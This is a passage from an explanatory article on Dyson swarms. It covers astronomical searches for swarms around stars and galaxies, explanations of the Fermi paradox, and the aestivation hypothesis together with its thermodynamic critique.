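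Computing on the Moon has made less progress. The company Lonestar sent a small data store there in early 2025, but the lander fell on its side and soon lost power. In the much bolder lunar proposal that Ellis quotes, robots would cover half the Moon with GPUs and solar panels. Its author "very conservatively" expects these to supply a billion times the computing of Colossus, an AI data centre in Memphis that opened in 2024 with 100,000 GPUs and needed roughly 100 megawatts to run them. A billion copies would need about eight times all the sunlight that reaches the Moon. If panels on half the surface converted a quarter of their light, the chips would have to be some 60 times as efficient as those in Colossus. According to the proposal, "a few turns of Moore's law" could raise the total to a trillion. That would take about 16 doublings of efficiency over Colossus, most of the way to the Landauer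 limit.

### Searches for swarms around other stars

If growth leads naturally to a Dyson swarm, some older civilization should have built one already. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across, so probes moving at 1 percent of the speed of light could cross it in ten million years. Sandberg and colleagues think some civilizations could have had a billion-year head start. A single expanding civilization could therefore have rebuilt the whole Milky Way by now.

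A swarm would be hard to hide. Its star would look too dim in visible light and, because of the swarm's waste heat, too bright in the infrared. A swarm at 300 kelvin would glow most strongly at a wavelength of about 10 micrometres. Warm dust glows in the same way, which is why most candidate swarms turn out to be natural.

Matías Suazo and colleagues published the best-known recent search in 2024, as part of Project Hephaistos at Uppsala University. They compared about five million stars with models of partly enclosed stars, using data from the Gaia and WISE satellites and a ground-based infrared survey. After removing young stars, nebulae and faulty measurements, they had seven candidates left. All seven are red dwarfs, which rarely have enough dust around them to explain so much infrared light.

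Tongtian Ren, Michael Garrett and Andrew Siemion soon found radio sources very close to three of the seven. They suggested that the extra infrared came from distant, dusty galaxies that happened to lie almost directly behind the stars. We should expect a few such coincidences in a sample of five million stars. In 2025 they examined one of the three with much sharper radio images and found the signature of a supermassive black hole pulling in matter in a background galaxy. This explanation is less certain for the four candidates without radio sources, but it could still apply, because many dusty galaxies are faint at radio wavelengths. Even if all seven were real, they would be fewer than two stars in a million.

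In another 2024 search, Gabriella Contardo and David Hogg examined about five million stars more like the Sun and found 53 with unexplained infrared light. They thought the most likely cause was debris, perhaps from collisions between planets. No search has yet confirmed a Dyson swarm.

### Searches of whole galaxies

Astronomers can also look for civilizations that have enclosed most of the stars in a galaxy. Wright and colleagues checked about 100,000 galaxies in the WISE data and found none in which nearly all the starlight had become waste heat. But a civilization might build something colder to get more work out of the light. In *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist*, Lacki (2016) considered galaxies wrapped in artificial dust about one degree warmer than the background radiation of space. Such galaxies would be bright microwave sources, but Lacki found none in the Planck satellite's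 catalogue, which rules out such dust in about three million galaxies.

These results barely constrain modest swarms. Lacki estimates that about 97 percent of a galaxy's starlight comes from stars brighter than the Sun, so a civilization could enclose every star no brighter than the Sun and divert only 3 percent of the galaxy's light. The firmest limit from the WISE search applies to galaxies where 85 percent of the starlight is diverted. Brighter stars are also harder to enclose, because a red giant several hundred times as bright as the Sun needs a swarm with several hundred times the collecting area to stay at the same temperature.

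### Why might there be none?

There may be no other civilizations in the galaxy. Estimates of their number multiply together several factors, such as the chance that life begins on a suitable planet, and some are uncertain by many orders of magnitude. Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord showed in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) why using a single best guess for each factor is misleading. For example, nine factors of 0.1 each, applied to 100 billion stars, give 100 civilizations, which makes an empty galaxy seem almost impossible. If each factor could be anything from 0 to 0.2, the average is still 100, but the chance of an empty galaxy is about one in five. Using realistic ranges and accounting for the failure to detect other civilizations, they put the chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy at 53 to 99.6 percent.

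If swarms are rare because life hardly ever begins, the empty sky is no evidence about what people will do with the Sun. If civilizations are common but collapse or stop growing before they build swarms, humanity will probably do the same. Hanson used the term "Great Filter" for whatever prevents dead matter from becoming an expanding civilization, and nobody knows whether humanity has already passed it.

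Hanson and three colleagues also pointed out in 2021 that few observers would see a civilization approaching if it spread at close to the speed of light, because it would arrive soon after its own light. In their model, such civilizations are so rare that humanity might not meet one for hundreds of millions of years.

Other civilizations' choosing not to expand would explain the silence only if every one of them, and every breakaway group, made that choice for billions of years. Lacki finds that unbelievable and credits the argument to the astrophysicist Michael Hart, who made it in 1975. The objection is weaker the rarer civilizations are. If only three ever arose in the Milky Way, it would not be strange for all three to have stayed home.

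### Waiting for a colder universe

Sandberg and colleagues proposed that older civilizations have already expanded and are now dormant. They called this the aestivation hypothesis, after animals that sleep through hot summers. Because the universe is cooling, a joule saved for later can erase more bits. Waiting until the universe cools to the minimum temperature Krauss and Starkman used would multiply the total computing by about 10³⁰.

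The wait would last 1.4 trillion years. By the paper's figures, the computing available per joule doubles only once every 10 to 14 billion years, so a civilization that faced even a one-in-ten-billion chance each year of losing its stored energy would do better to use it now. Sandberg and colleagues reply that a mature civilization would have removed nearly all such risks, and that minds able to pause themselves would not notice the wait. They also suggest that the civilization might start computing earlier, after about 270 billion years, when the universe will have cooled to 10⁻⁸ kelvin and further cooling will no longer make stored bits more reliable.

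The hypothesis also assumes that some civilizations matured long before humanity, spread over large regions, learned to act together and kept rivals out, all while remaining nearly invisible. They should also be suppressing natural processes that waste resources they will want later. Stars are still burning their fuel, which seems to be such a waste, but fusion releases less than 1 percent of the energy in a star's mass, so a civilization that knew how to release the rest might not care.

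The most damaging criticism, which concerns the thermodynamics, came in 2019 from Charles Bennett, the physicist behind reversible computing, together with Hanson and Jess Riedel. They argued that the scarce resource is order rather than energy. Erasing a random bit means moving its disorder into something else. Besides the background radiation, any physical system that is not yet as disordered as it could be can take that disorder, losing one bit of order for each bit erased, whatever the temperature. Sandberg and colleagues had themselves noted that erasure could use up the order in a collection of atomic spins instead of energy, but they expected that making such a collection would take work unless nature supplied it. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel replied that the universe is already full of suitable systems, so a civilization that uses them gains nothing by waiting.
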